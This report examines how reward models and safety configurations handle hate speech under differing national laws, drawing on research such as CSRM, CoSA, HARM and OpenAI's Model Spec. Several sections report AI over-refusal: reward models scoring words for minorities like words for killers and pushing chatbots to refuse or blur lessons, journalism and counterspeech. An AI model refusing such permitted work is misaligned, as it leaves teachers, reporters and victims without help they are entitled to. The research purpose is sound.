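If each country supplies a third of the data, the average is 58.3 percent and the gap is +0.34, so the reward model scores compliance higher for everyone. If 80 percent of the annotators are Indian and 10 percent come from each of the other countries, the average is 24.5 percent and the gap is −1.13, so it scores refusal higher for everyone. If the other two countries split the rest equally, the result switches when Indians make up about 45 percent of the annotators. Only the mix of annotators differs between these cases, not the laws or anyone's opinions.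 A company that moved its annotation work to a cheaper country could therefore change its harm standard without anyone deciding to.

Reinforcement learning then turns a narrow lead into a near-certainty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to training, gives the formula for the ideal case. Training multiplies the model's original odds of complying by e^(βd), where d is the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing, and β measures how heavily training weighs reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model was evenly split at first, β is 10, and 58.3 percent of annotators' judgments favour complying, the trained model complies about 97 percent of the time.

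### Why identical prompts get identical answers

A reward model that receives only a prompt and an answer must give the same score to the same text. If a user in Delhi and a user in Chicago type the same English sentence, the language model produces any given answer with the same probability for both, and more data or longer training cannot change that.

It is possible to calculate the smallest error this leaves. Suppose a share Q of requests comes from countries where refusing is correct, and complying is correct in the rest. A model that complies with probability c is then wrong this often:

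error = Q·c + (1 − Q)·(1 − c)

The lowest possible error rate is the smaller of Q and 1 − Q. If the three countries send equal numbers of requests and refusal is correct only in India, any model is wrong on at least a third of them. The model with mostly Indian annotators refuses in all three countries and is wrong on two thirds of requests, because its annotators don't come from the same mix of countries as its users.

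The reward model's estimate of opinion is also wrong for at least one country. Any single figure is at least 42.5 points from at least one of India's 10 percent and America's 95 percent. The equal-shares average is 48 points from India's figure. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related lower bound on how badly the trained language model serves a group, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

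Prompts contain some clues to the user's country, mainly their language. But many Indians write to chatbots in English, and a prompt in Hindi may come from London. To remove the bound, a developer has to supply the missing information, for example by giving the reward model written rules along with the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues do.

### What the comparisons leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's country is one example, and their religion, caste or the instructions they were following can be others. The paper proves that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a voting method. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators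 prefer it to another answer.

With only two answers, this is the same as counting votes, but a third answer can change the result. In another invented example, the model could also write a mild satire, and 55 percent of annotators rank the full satire first, the mild one second and refusal last. The other 45 percent rank the mild satire first, refusal second and the full satire last.

| Answer | Preferred to full satire | Preferred to mild satire | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
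|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full satire | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mild satire | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The mild satire wins, although most annotators would rather have the full one. Halpern and colleagues say the method generally favours answers that few people strongly dislike, which can mean bland ones. No country's law requires that compromise, though a developer might be happy with it. An English user gets milder satire than Parliament's protection allows, and an Indian court might still find it malicious.

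The result also depends on how the votes are processed and which answers are compared. According to the survey, many prominent developers first replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The full satire then wins, because it beats each of the other answers by 55 to 45. Near-duplicate answers can also make it win. If the comparisons include nine mild satires that differ only in wording, each ties with the other eight, and its Borda count falls to 54.5 percent, just below the full satire's.

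Annotators can also manipulate the ranking. If the 55 percent falsely report that they prefer refusal to the mild satire, the mild satire's count drops to 45 percent and they get the full satire they wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. The incentive matters more for hate speech than for most topics, because annotators may have strong political reasons to want a particular answer.

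Comparisons also don't record how much an annotator cares. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. A caste joke could similarly amuse nine annotators mildly and humiliate the tenth. The paper proves that no algorithm can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. It also warns against just giving extreme preferences more weight. Whoever expressed the most outrage would then set the harm standard, which India's courts try to prevent by imagining how a strong-minded reader would react.

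One inexpensive improvement is to ask each annotator for more than one comparison and record who made each one. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between two groups with strong opposing preferences. The survey cites proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

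Developers can also test whether annotators' judgements depend on information missing from the reward model's data. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. This makes it possible to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. The method was tested on Anthropic data in which some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. These annotators differed in their instructions, not their nationality. A developer could run the same test on judgements of hate speech from several countries, although a low r² would not be enough to tell whether country, religion or careless labelling was responsible.

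### Can training protect the smaller group?

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training several reward models instead of one. Their method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then uses a "max-min" rule, which trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

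An experiment on max-min training used GPT-4 to play two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70 percent of the time. This fell to 49 percent when the other group was twice as large, and to 42 percent, worse than tossing a coin, when it was ten times as large. A language model trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original model in 55 percent of comparisons by the larger group's standards but only 45 percent by the smaller group's. With max-min training, the figures were 57.5 and 60 percent. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows only that the method works for simulated people with clear-cut preferences.

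How this would work on the religious satire is less clear, because a model cannot both write the satire and refuse to write it. In a smaller experiment from the same paper, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, but a model can write reviews that are both.

Max-min also requires comparing rewards between groups, which preference data provide no way to do. In the invented example, the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing is −2.20 for Indian annotators, +0.85 for Germans and +2.94 for Americans. If refusing scores zero for every group, complying leaves Indians worst off at −2.20, so the model should refuse everywhere. If complying scores zero instead, refusing leaves Americans worst off at −2.94, so the model should comply everywhere. Both choices of zero fit the data equally well, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between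 scores. The developer therefore has to choose where to set zero, and that choice determines whether the model complies or refuses.

Later work has measured how much worse off a single reward model can leave users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe such a model as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" user. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average benefit any model could give real users and the average benefit the trained model gives them. If b measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer, then for large b the standard method's distortion is at least about b, and it can grow exponentially when training must also keep the model close to its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has a distortion of about b/2, the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person.

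Nash learning drops the single score and looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of the comparisons against any rival model's. This improves average benefit but doesn't solve the problem of conflicting laws. When there are only two answers, it gives everyone the one that most annotators prefer. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it chooses at random among the three. Random choice would be a poor way to apply a rule about unlawful speech, because a user could receive the satire on one attempt and a refusal on the next.

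Other researchers have worked on identifying the groups. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) find that a single model for different types of user should learn from the average reward across types, and that this requires extra information about the annotators. *MiCRo* (2025) treats each annotation as coming from one of several hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer with several reward models can show users several answers, merge them into a consensus, pick one at random, or choose the model that fits the user. Only the last option lets the developer reliably refuse the satire in India and write it in the United States.

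### Combining the laws on purpose

A developer that wants one rule for everyone can choose that rule itself rather than leave it to an average. It could have its model refuse whatever any country on its list prohibits, only what all of them prohibit, or what most of them prohibit. The table shows the result of each rule for the four test statements, using the laws of Germany, the United States, India, England and Canada. "Probably an offence" counts as prohibited. "Depends" means the result depends on whether the developer treats doubtful cases as prohibited.

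| Request | Refuse what any prohibits | Refuse what all prohibit | Refuse what most prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Leaflet denying the Holocaust | Refuse | Write | Depends |
| (b) Religious satire | Depends | Write | Write |
| (c) Speech calling immigrants vermin | Refuse | Write | Refuse |
| (c) The same speech about a low-ranked caste | Refuse | Write | Depends |
| (d) History worksheet | Write | Write | Write |

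Under the "any" rule, each country added to the list can only increase the number of refusals. The strictest government on each subject therefore sets the rule for every user. If the developer added a country that jails people for criticising its president, the model would have to stop writing such criticism for everyone.

The "all" rule has the opposite problem, since each added country can only remove refusals. With the United States on the list, the model would write all four texts, and little would remain prohibited beyond serious threats and incitement to immediate violence. The model may not learn even those prohibitions if the developer relies on pooled preference data to teach them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple, restricted kind of reward model can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers. The proof does not show how often this happens, but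 it is a reason to test directly whether the model refuses the few things that every country prohibits.

Following the majority of legal systems allows the satire and refuses the speech about immigrants, but this result depends on how the votes are counted. The European Union could count as one legal system or as 27, and India could count the same as Canada or, by population, about 35 times as much. Two of the five answers in the table also depend on how the developer handles legal doubt.

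The result also depends on whether a developer takes a majority of the countries' verdicts or a majority on each part of the offence. Suppose one country protects the targeted group and prohibits the conduct, a second protects the group but allows the conduct, and a third prohibits the conduct but doesn't protect the group. Only the first would convict. But two of the three protect the group and two prohibit the conduct, so a developer that took a majority on each part would refuse a text that most of the countries allow.

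Despite these problems, each of the three rules has one advantage over an accidental average, because users and critics can read the rule and object to it. In the invented example, the pooled reward model happens to agree with the majority rule on the satire when the shares of annotators are equal. It stops agreeing when the developer hires more annotators in India, and no published document would record the change.

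### When naming hate looks like expressing it

All five laws allow the history worksheet, so all three rules do as well. A reward model may still give it a lower score if it has learned to penalize certain words, whether a text expresses hate or only mentions it.

Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, looked for this problem in explanations of offensive posts. They started with 30,899 posts, many of which had human notes on the group targeted and the stereotype implied. Four language models each wrote three explanations of every post, 370,788 in total. For one explanation, the model was given only the post. For another, it was also told whether people had found the post offensive. For the third, it was given the notes on the group and the stereotype as well.

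On offensive posts, people preferred the fullest explanation to the barest in 60 percent of cases. Two existing reward models, ArmoRM and URM, did so in only 34 and 25 percent. The researchers also rewrote some of the fullest explanations in vaguer language. One was about a joke involving a computer painted black, which relies on stereotypes about Black people. ArmoRM gave the original explanation, which spelled out the stereotypes, a score of 0.0015. It gave 0.0295 to a version saying that the joke "can invoke racial stereotypes", without naming any. On average, the vaguer versions scored 37 percent higher. In the published examples they were also shorter and more tentative, so the missing stereotypes may not explain the whole difference.

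The human evidence is more limited than the size of the dataset suggests. Crowd workers in five English-speaking countries judged 200 sets of explanations, and the researchers discarded 257 of their 600 responses as unreliable. People put the three explanations in the expected order only 23 percent of the time, not far above the 17 percent expected by chance. The study gives good reason to think that the two reward models tend to have the opposite preference from most readers on offensive posts, but it doesn't show that the more explicit explanation is always better.

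The team's own reward model, HARM, reweights the separate qualities that ArmoRM measures, such as coherence. It scores the fullest explanation above the barest in 87 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for human readers across all posts. Its rate is higher because its training data was based on the assumption that fuller explanations are better for offensive posts. So far the researchers have used HARM only to score explanations, not to train a language model.

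One example suggests that the confusion can begin in the data. It is a post by a Hmong American customer who asked for Pixar stamps. A smiling clerk offered Chinese New Year stamps instead, then said thank you in Chinese. The customer is reporting a stereotype, but the model's fullest explanation is that the post is offensive because it perpetuates stereotypes about Asian people. A reward model that learned from such examples would penalise people for describing what happened to them.

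Vecchi and colleagues built on *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, in which Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models, including ArmoRM and URM. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every token in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as the answer. One model scored "love" and "wonder" near the top and "blacks" near the bottom, alongside "killers", "massacres" and "Hitler". Across the models, they found that references to gay people, Black people and Jews scored systematically low. One-word answers to an odd question are far from ordinary use, and the plural noun "blacks" often appears in hostile writing, but a reward model still should not score a word for a group of people like a word for murderers.

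Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. This is plausible because annotators of harmlessness data often rejected the answer that named a minority or repeated a slur. The reward model can reduce its training error by giving low scores to answers that contain such words. Common tests don't catch the mistake because, as Vecchi and colleagues note, the safety sections of leading benchmarks mostly check that a reward model prefers refusals to harmful answers.

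Reinforcement learning on such scores would push a chatbot towards vagueness or over-refusal where people need it to be specific. A pupil who asks why an old cartoon is antisemitic learns little from being told that it reinforces harmful generalisations. A reporter covering a rally has to say what the crowd chanted, and someone complaining to the police about hate speech has to quote what was said. Counterspeech would also suffer, because anyone answering Grok's claim about the gas chambers has to state the claim before explaining why it is false. Neither study tested these tasks, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

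Hiring annotators in more countries would not correct this error, because annotators everywhere may reject most answers that contain slurs. The reward model needs comparisons where both answers contain the same offensive words and differ only in how they use them, such as a slogan quoted in a lesson and the same slogan shouted as a threat. It also needs comparisons where annotators prefer the answer that names the stereotype.

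## Can a reward model take the country's rules as an input?

A reward model that receives only a prompt and an answer has to score the same text identically in Delhi and Chicago. The obvious repair is to add the applicable rules as a third input:

r(prompt, answer) → r(prompt, answer, rules)

A reward model that takes the country's rules as an input can give the same text different scores in different countries. A comic booklet about a religion's founder could score high under English rules and low under Indian ones, with no need to average the two. This works only if someone supplies the right rules and the model uses them.

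Jiang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Meta, built a reward model that takes rules as an input, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM). The rules are in a safety configuration, a list of categories such as violence or discrimination, each with a guideline in ordinary language. Given the conversation, the chatbot's last answer and the configuration, the model outputs a label, "safe" or "unsafe", and a score.

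### How the model learns to use the rules

Most safety datasets apply one fixed list of categories, so a model can learn the labels without using the list. Jiang and colleagues kept the conversations from such datasets but changed the rules, which required no new human labels.

They began by changing which categories appear. For each conversation, a language model invents one category that the answer would violate and one that it would not. The training program randomly drops some of the original categories and may insert either of the new ones. The label then follows from a simple rule:

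label = "unsafe" if the configuration contains a category that the answer violates, otherwise "safe"

If an answer mocks a religion's founder and the configuration lists only violence, the label is "safe". If the program adds a category for insults to religious figures, the label becomes "unsafe". The answer is the same in both examples, so the model can label both correctly only by using the list of categories.

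The researchers also varied how strict each guideline is. A language model divides a category into subcategories, ranks them by severity and writes a series of guidelines. The first forbids only the most severe subcategory, the next forbids the two most severe, and so on. These rewrites are unreliable, and a guideline meant to be laxer sometimes catches more. The team therefore had a classifier apply each pair of guidelines to the same conversations and calculated

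dominance = (conversations flagged under both guidelines) / (conversations flagged under the laxer one)

They kept a pair only if a statistical test gave 95 percent confidence that its dominance was above 0.95. If the stricter guideline catches everything the laxer one does, 59 flagged conversations are enough to pass. If it misses one, the pair needs 93.

The test doesn't check whether the stricter guideline catches anything extra, so two guidelines with identical effects would also pass. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the retained pairs by hand and found that 85 percent were in the intended order, with an agreement between the two of 0.7 (kappa). So the model probably learns nothing, or the wrong thing, from some of the training pairs.

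Training combines two penalties. The first is the usual one for giving the correct label a low probability. The second uses the model's score, which is the log-odds that the answer is safe:

s = ln(P("safe") / P("unsafe"))

reward penalty = −ln(sigmoid(s under laxer rules − s under stricter rules))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but it compares one answer under two sets of rules instead of two answers to one prompt. If the model gives the answer a 90 percent chance of being safe under the laxer rules and 60 percent under the stricter ones, the penalty is 0.15. If it gives the same chance under both, the penalty is 0.69. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since the trained model gives higher scores under laxer rules.

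### How well it works

CSRM reached an F1 of 94.6 percent on CoSApien, a benchmark from *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) with 200 prompts and five sets of rules. The next best model scored 86.9. On DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations from *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), CSRM scored 75.8 percent, a small gain over the 73.4 scored by the ordinary Llama model from which the team built it.

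None of these tests used a real hate speech statute. The rules in CoSApien belong to imaginary organisations, including a game developer, a public prosecutor's office and a book publisher in the Arab world. The game developer allows hateful dialogue about nationalities but not about race or religion. DynaBench consists largely of business rules, such as a ban on offering discounts. Specialists wrote such rules to be usable, whereas hate speech laws contain terms such as "public peace" and "enmity", which courts have spent decades interpreting.

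One of two smaller experiments relevant to drafting a country's configuration tested CSRM on answers that violated a single category. CSRM flagged 84 percent of them under the full rules and about 72 percent after the team deleted the category. The figure fell to about 14 percent only when the team replaced the category with an explicit permission. Leaving a subject out of the rules is therefore not enough to stop the model from flagging it. A configuration for England would have to state that people may ridicule religion, and an American one would need a long list of permissions.

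In the second experiment, the configuration both prohibited and permitted the same content. CSRM flagged 59 percent of 29 hate speech examples, compared with 79 percent under the prohibition alone and 10 percent under the permission alone. In German law, the exemption for teaching prevails over the ban on Nazi symbols, so a judge would not compromise between them. A developer would probably do better to write the exception into the prohibition than to list it separately.

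CSRM also scored best on two tests of over-refusal, which contain harmless requests that look dangerous. Its F1 was 0.94 on XSTest and 0.83 on OR-Bench. But the team tested the reward model on artificial replies, each made up of the word "Sure" followed by the request, so the tests did not include a chatbot's own answers or refusals.

The better evidence comes from training chatbots. The researchers trained a small Mistral model to follow each of the five CoSApien rule sets, using CSRM or another model to reward safety and a separate model to reward helpfulness. CSRM produced the best combined score in all ten comparisons, which covered two training methods for each rule set. But under reinforcement learning, the improvement over ordinary Llama came from helpfulness, and safety was lower than with Llama in all five settings. For the Arab publisher, helpfulness rose from 3.80 to 4.75 while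 safety fell from 0.92 to 0.77. A publisher might accept that trade-off, but it is less attractive if the rules are criminal law.

These experiments also produced a separate chatbot for each set of rules. With CSRM, the developer doesn't have to collect new annotations or train a new reward model when a law changes. The developer must still retrain the chatbot with reinforcement learning, unless the chatbot also takes the rules as an input.

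### Why strictness is the wrong scale for law

In each pair of guidelines, the stricter one is supposed to forbid nearly everything the laxer one does. National hate speech laws mostly don't fit this pattern. Suppose that German law forbids 100 texts in a test set, and Indian law forbids 60 of those and 40 others. The dominance is 0.6 in both directions, so the filter discards the pair whichever country the developer calls stricter. Discarding the pair is correct, but the model then learns nothing from the strictness training about how German and Indian law differ.

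Ranking the countries anyway would do more damage. If the training data treated Germany as stricter than India in general, the reward model would learn to give lower scores to religious satire for German users, even though Indian law restricts it more.

Adding and removing categories suits law better because it needs no ranking. A developer could write separate categories for denying the Nazi genocide, insulting a religion to outrage its followers and abusing someone by caste name in public, then select those that apply in each country. This part of the training also contributed most to CSRM's performance on unfamiliar rules. Without it, the CoSApien score fell from 94.6 to 81.5. Adjusting strictness is still useful within a country, for example if a parliament replaces "trivialises" with "grossly trivialises". Neither technique provides information about the speaker's intention or audience.

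### Giving the rules to the chatbot

Zhang and colleagues had earlier put the rules in the chatbot's own system prompt, an approach they call controllable safety alignment (CoSA). They reasoned that retraining a model for every group of users would be too expensive, so their method trains one model once to follow many sets of rules. Each of eight risk categories can be allowed or forbidden, which gives 256 combinations, and ten templates turn these into 2,560 written sets of rules.

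To create preference data, the team scored answers by applying a small penalty for each allowed risk, a medium penalty for failing to address the request, and a large penalty for each forbidden risk. This taught the chatbot to use permitted material when the request called for it, and to refuse rather than break a rule.

On CoSApien, human judges found that 77 percent of the trained chatbot's answers were helpful and followed the rules, while 8 percent were helpful but broke them. For a comparison model that received the rules and five examples, but not this training, the figures were 64.5 and 23.5 percent. Requests that the rules only partly allowed remained difficult. Both models were small and are now old, and current models follow long instructions much better. However, legal rules also tend to be least clear on these mixed requests.

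Under this scheme, an organisation using the model submits a configuration for the developer to review. Ordinary users then reach the chatbot through an interface that already contains the approved text, which they cannot edit. Without the review, anyone could remove the rule against hate speech.

*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) puts the countries' rules into the weights instead. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo draft cultural norms and public policies for 50 countries, then verified them with other checks, including human annotators. The resulting database of 7,447 norms and 6,652 policies is much broader than speech law, covering matters such as flying drones in Tokyo's parks and building near historic sites. They turned it into 45,746 preference pairs. In some, the worse answer stated a false rule, and in others it stated the right rule but was inappropriate, for instance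 because it failed to warn the user.

The trained model chose the right kind of response, such as a warning or a plain answer, 73 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for GPT-4-turbo. It mentioned half of the relevant guidelines, while GPT-4-turbo mentioned 38 percent. Even when given the correct guidelines, GPT-4-turbo mentioned only 37 percent of them. Newer models would probably use the supplied text better, but this result is a reason not to assume that a rule in the prompt will affect the answer.

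### Checking answers with a separate classifier

A developer can leave the chatbot unchanged and have a second model check its answers against a written policy. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard to do this, using 40,000 different policies. It scored 73.1 percent on DynaBench when it reasoned before answering and 72.5 when it gave a quick verdict. Llama Guard 3, which mainly applies a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1. DynaGuard can also explain the violation so that the chatbot can revise its answer.

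Long policies are a problem for such classifiers. The accuracy of Qwen3, DynaGuard's base model, fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. *AdaGuard* (2026) addresses a related weakness by training classifiers to identify every rule an AI agent's behaviour violates, instead of just reporting a violation. For legal rules, that would help a developer find which offence to check.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two free models that reason through a policy supplied with the text. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, which lets it revise its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing power. To limit this, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look.

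In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged a text correctly under every supplied policy only 46.3 percent of the time. One mistake made the whole result wrong, so accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. For example, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies would get all five right about 47 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent. A chatbot serving one user may need only one country's policy. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better, but few countries have that many legally labelled examples.

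The closest tests with real statutes are less encouraging. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* gave four models varying amounts of information about German insult and defamation law. The best combination of model and information caught 74 percent of the criminal posts, but more than half of the posts it flagged were lawful. The other models' best versions missed between 26 and 57 percent of the criminal posts. Models in this study did better with concrete detail than with abstract legal knowledge, but earlier work it cites on section 130 found the reverse, so it is unclear how much of a statute a developer should paste into a policy.

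A fairer test of country-specific rules would hold the facts constant and change the law. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning, pairs each neutral set of facts with its conclusion under each of several legal systems. A developer could use the same design for hate speech and measure whether the reward changes when it should.

### Training a model for each country

A separate fine-tuned model for each country would not have to interpret a configuration with every request. But the developer would have to train, test and host each model, and train it again whenever that country's law changed. The rules would also be harder for outsiders to inspect, because they would be spread through the model's weights.

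No study seems to have directly compared this method with a configurable model on hate speech law. The closest evidence is *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), which used 2,303 questions and found that Chinese models complied more than others with China's content rules. The gap was wider on constitutional compliance and "socialist core values" than on some other subjects. These results are consistent with national training working, but the models also differed in their developers and data, and the rules covered much more than hate speech.

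### Putting a legal limit on personal settings

Some researchers would adjust moderation to each person instead of each country. In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user's preferences conflict with the law. They trained a hate speech detector with a separate output for each annotator, to imitate that person's judgements. About 4 percent of the annotators were "extreme", meaning that for more than half of the texts they rated, the most common judgement was "hateful" but theirs was "not hateful".

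The team then ran the detector on HateCheck, a set of clear-cut hateful and harmless sentences. When personalised to the extreme annotators, it caught only 42 percent of the hateful sentences. When personalised to everyone else, it caught 87 percent, and an ordinary detector trained on majority votes caught 94 percent. The hateful sentences that the personalised detector missed included open threats.

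The remedy was to give GPT-4o-mini a prompt based on the EU Framework Decision and let it overrule the detector whenever it classified a text as illegal with high confidence. This raised the F1 on HateCheck by more than 30 points for the extreme annotators. On the original dataset, the detector's average match with people's own preferences changed by less than one point.

The remedy works as a general filter for hate, but the study does not show that it enforces the law. HateCheck includes attacks on women, gay people and disabled people, groups that the Framework Decision does not list. A classifier that applied the decision literally would have let those sentences through, yet this one caught 99.6 percent of all the hateful sentences, so it was probably applying a broader idea of hate. The posts that Zufall and colleagues labelled under the EU scheme would be a more exact test, although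 few of them were punishable. The override can also only add prohibitions. It cannot restore lawful speech that the detector has blocked, so it would not fix over-refusal.

The approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Main cost | When a law changes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurable reward model | Reinforcement learning for each set of rules | Edit the rules, then retrain the chatbot | Still penalises content after its category is deleted |
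| Rules in the chatbot's prompt (CoSA) | One round of special training and longer prompts | Edit the rules | Mishandles partly allowed requests |
| Country guidelines in training (SafeWorld) | Collecting and checking guidelines, then training | Write new examples and retrain | Omits relevant rules or keeps outdated ones |
| Policy-reading classifier | A second model running beside the chatbot | Edit the policy | Makes more mistakes with long or multiple policies |
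| National models | Training, testing and hosting for each country | Retrain that country's model | Applies the old law until retraining |
| Boundary classifier over personal settings | A second model running beside the detector | Edit the prompt | Blocks hateful speech that the law allows |

Editing a policy may take minutes, but checking the result takes longer. The developer needs examples that lawyers have labelled under the new law, and a changed sentence in the policy may affect answers on subjects it was not meant to cover.

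### Which country's rules apply?

All of the country-based methods depend on choosing the right country, and chatbots choose badly when no country is named. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short questions about public rules and services, each in both English and Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 percent of the English responses and China's in 53.3 percent of the Chinese ones. All seven models showed the same tendency. One annotator labelled most of the responses, and the study covered only two languages, but defaulting to American law in English is a serious problem for users in Delhi, Lagos or London.

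An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, is better evidence of where a person is. Databases that match IP addresses to places have improved since the Yahoo case, but a virtual private network still hides a person's location, and an office network can make an employee appear to be in another country. An account's billing address or telephone number is more stable, but it may be wrong for years after someone emigrates.

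A company that deploys the chatbot can declare where its customers are. A German school system knows that its pupils are in Germany, while a worldwide writing app knows much less about where its users are. Declaring the location would fit CoSA's review process, because the developer could approve the German rules before pupils use the chatbot. The developer should also compare the declaration with actual traffic. Otherwise, a company could choose American rules for customers who are mostly in Berlin.

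These signals conflict when users travel. If a German tourist in Chicago asks a model to write a speech, her account indicates Germany but her internet connection indicates the United States. American law would ordinarily govern a speech she gives in Chicago, but if she publishes it online in German for readers at home, German law may apply too. A developer could train the model to refuse whatever either country forbids, but this would increase over-refusal.

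Location is even less useful when someone writes in one country for readers in another. An American in Chicago might ask for a leaflet denying the Holocaust to hand out in Berlin. The internet connection, account and language would all suggest the wrong law, and only the request would show that the readers are in Germany. German courts also consider the audience, as the Hamburg court did in the xAI case. A system therefore has to distinguish between where the user is and where they intend to publish.

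Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for a missing location or state which country its answer covers. Stating the country works for a question about tax but not for a request to write a leaflet, since labeling the leaflet "lawful in the United States" would not stop anyone from distributing it in Germany. Asking every user for a location would be tiresome and is often unnecessary, so the system could first compare the rules of the plausible countries and ask only if they lead to different results. All five countries compared earlier allow the history worksheet, so a teacher who requests it need not say where the school is.

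The developer would have reason to ask users where they plan to publish, even though some will lie. A false answer is evidence that the user deliberately evaded a safeguard, which matters when a court decides who is responsible for the text.

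## How do AI companies handle local speech law now?

OpenAI publishes detailed rules on hateful speech and national law in its Model Spec, which it has revised several times since May 2024. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, obeying the law and avoiding hateful content were both top-level rules in the February 2025 version. By October 2025, OpenAI had put them on different levels.

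### OpenAI's two rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and no message to the model can override them, even one from OpenAI. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them for a particular product or type of user. Instructions from developers, then users, rank below both.

A root rule bans hateful content. The ban covers "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" a protected group, and it lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." A system rule requires the model to comply with applicable legal limits, which may depend on where the developer and the user are.

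As a result, OpenAI can tighten the ban on hate to fit national law but can't relax it. It could instruct a model serving Germany to withhold more than the Spec requires. It couldn't use a system message to let the model write racial abuse for Americans on the ground that the First Amendment protects it. The ban is part of OpenAI's global minimum, the rules a developer applies in every country. Any extra restriction for Germany would be a local rule, which a developer adds to that minimum for one country.

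When the law makes the model leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the Spec also requires each answer to state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. This duty doesn't apply to refusals under the hate rule, because those don't depend on local law. So if a user in Berlin gets a refusal that doesn't mention German law, they can't conclude that the text would be lawful there.

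Under the Spec's section on illicit behaviour, the model must never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If OpenAI applied the same principle to speech, the model couldn't ask whether a leaflet was meant for Chicago or Berlin, which would make it harder to work out which law applies.

OpenAI first replaced this version in December 2025, when it added principles for users under 18. It changed the text again on 18 August 2026, mainly on teenagers and false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). On 29 October it published a reorganised text, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as built around five values, including minimising harm and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the levels of authority essentially unchanged. The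 "red lines", commitments such as never allowing the models to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, were also the same. But the new description of root rules puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", which Mowshowitz considers a mistake. The update also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Norms about religion and caste differ between countries as much as the laws do, so this default could add to local variation.

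### How the hate rule compares with the laws

The October 2025 hate rule doesn't match any of the five countries' laws. The table applies it to the four test statements.

| Request | Likely result under the Spec | Where the law differs most |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Leaflet denying the Holocaust | **Unclear.** The hate rule doesn't mention denial, so the result depends on whether the text demeans Jews | An offence in Germany |
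| (b) Religious satire | **Probably allowed.** It attacks a religion's founder, not its followers | Possibly an offence in India |
| (c) Speech calling people vermin | **Refused** for a national group, and probably for a caste | Lawful in the United States |
| (d) History worksheet | **Allowed**, if it treats the slogan critically | Lawful in all five countries |

The rule is much stricter than American law. It requires no intent, no audience and no likely effect, so a single insult in a private chat is enough to break it. It also does not clearly allow reclaimed slurs, because its exception covers only critical, analytical and educational uses. Simon Tam won the right to register his band's name, The Slants, as a trademark, but a model that followed the rule literally might refuse to write the band a song that used the word.

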